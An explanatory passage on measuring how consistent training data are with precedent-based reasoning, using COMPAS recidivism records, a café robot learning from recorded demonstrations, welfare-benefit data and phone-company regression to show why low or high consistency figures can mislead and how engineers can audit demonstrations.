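COMPAS records whether people in the United States committed another crime within two years of an arrest. Its low consistency comes from a few people with surprising outcomes. A 23-year-old man with 11 past offences didn't reoffend, which under the model means that anyone older with fewer offences, and no worse on the other features, shouldn't either. A 49-year-old woman with no past offences did reoffend, which means that anyone younger with more offences, and no better on the other features, should too. Together, these two rows contradict 4,061 others.

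Whether somebody reoffends isn't a decision, so there is no reason for it to follow precedent. When van Woerkom and colleagues replaced the outcomes with the judgments of a rule that assessed risk from age and past offences, consistency rose to 100%. Demonstrations are decisions, so they should behave more like the relabelled data, except where the demonstrator made mistakes.

However, one mistaken recording can greatly reduce consistency. In the café owner's forty recordings, empty, unattended mugs went to the sink and full, attended ones stayed. If the owner once absent-mindedly clears a full mug in front of a customer, that recording implies that the robot should clear every mug, since no mug could be a weaker candidate for clearing. The new recording and the 20 recordings of mugs left alone contradict each other, so consistency falls from 100% to 49% (20 of 41 recordings). The engineer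 should therefore look for the recordings that contradict the most others before concluding that the owner is erratic.

A low consistency figure can also mean that the list of features is wrong. The welfare benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital, and a fixed rule determined every outcome, so the data contain no mistakes. But a long distance to the hospital counts against a claim if the spouse is staying there, and in favour of it if the spouse is an outpatient. The model requires each feature to always favour the same side. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the rows to match, consistency reached 100%.

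#### Why a high figure can mislead

Consistency can also be high because the cases have little bearing on one another. For the phone company, regression raised consistency from 59.2% to 95.6%, but it also raised the number of landmarks, which are cases whose outcome no other case forces, from 1,259 to 6,009. With regression, the other cases would have settled the right outcome for only about one case in seven. An audit should report how many cases the others force correctly, how many they leave open, and how many they contradict.

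Van Woerkom and colleagues' software can search for a situation that the existing cases leave open. An engineer could use it to find the next question to ask the café owner, add the answer as a new precedent, and search again.

A robot whose actions agree with the precedents isn't necessarily following them. It may leave every full, attended mug because it responds to the coats on the chairs. The engineer can draw paired tests from the precedents to check this. Suppose the precedents require the robot to carry away an empty mug at an empty seat but leave a full one there. These two situations differ only in the mug's contents, and the engineer already knows what the robot should do in each.

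Both tests depend on the same list of factors, so neither will reveal that the robot ignores saucers unless saucers are on the list. Influence scores don't need a list. When a customer complains about an empty mug that had a saucer on top, the engineer can use the scores to find the recordings that made the robot's action more likely. Watching them, the engineer may notice that none of the mugs the owner cleared had a saucer on it.
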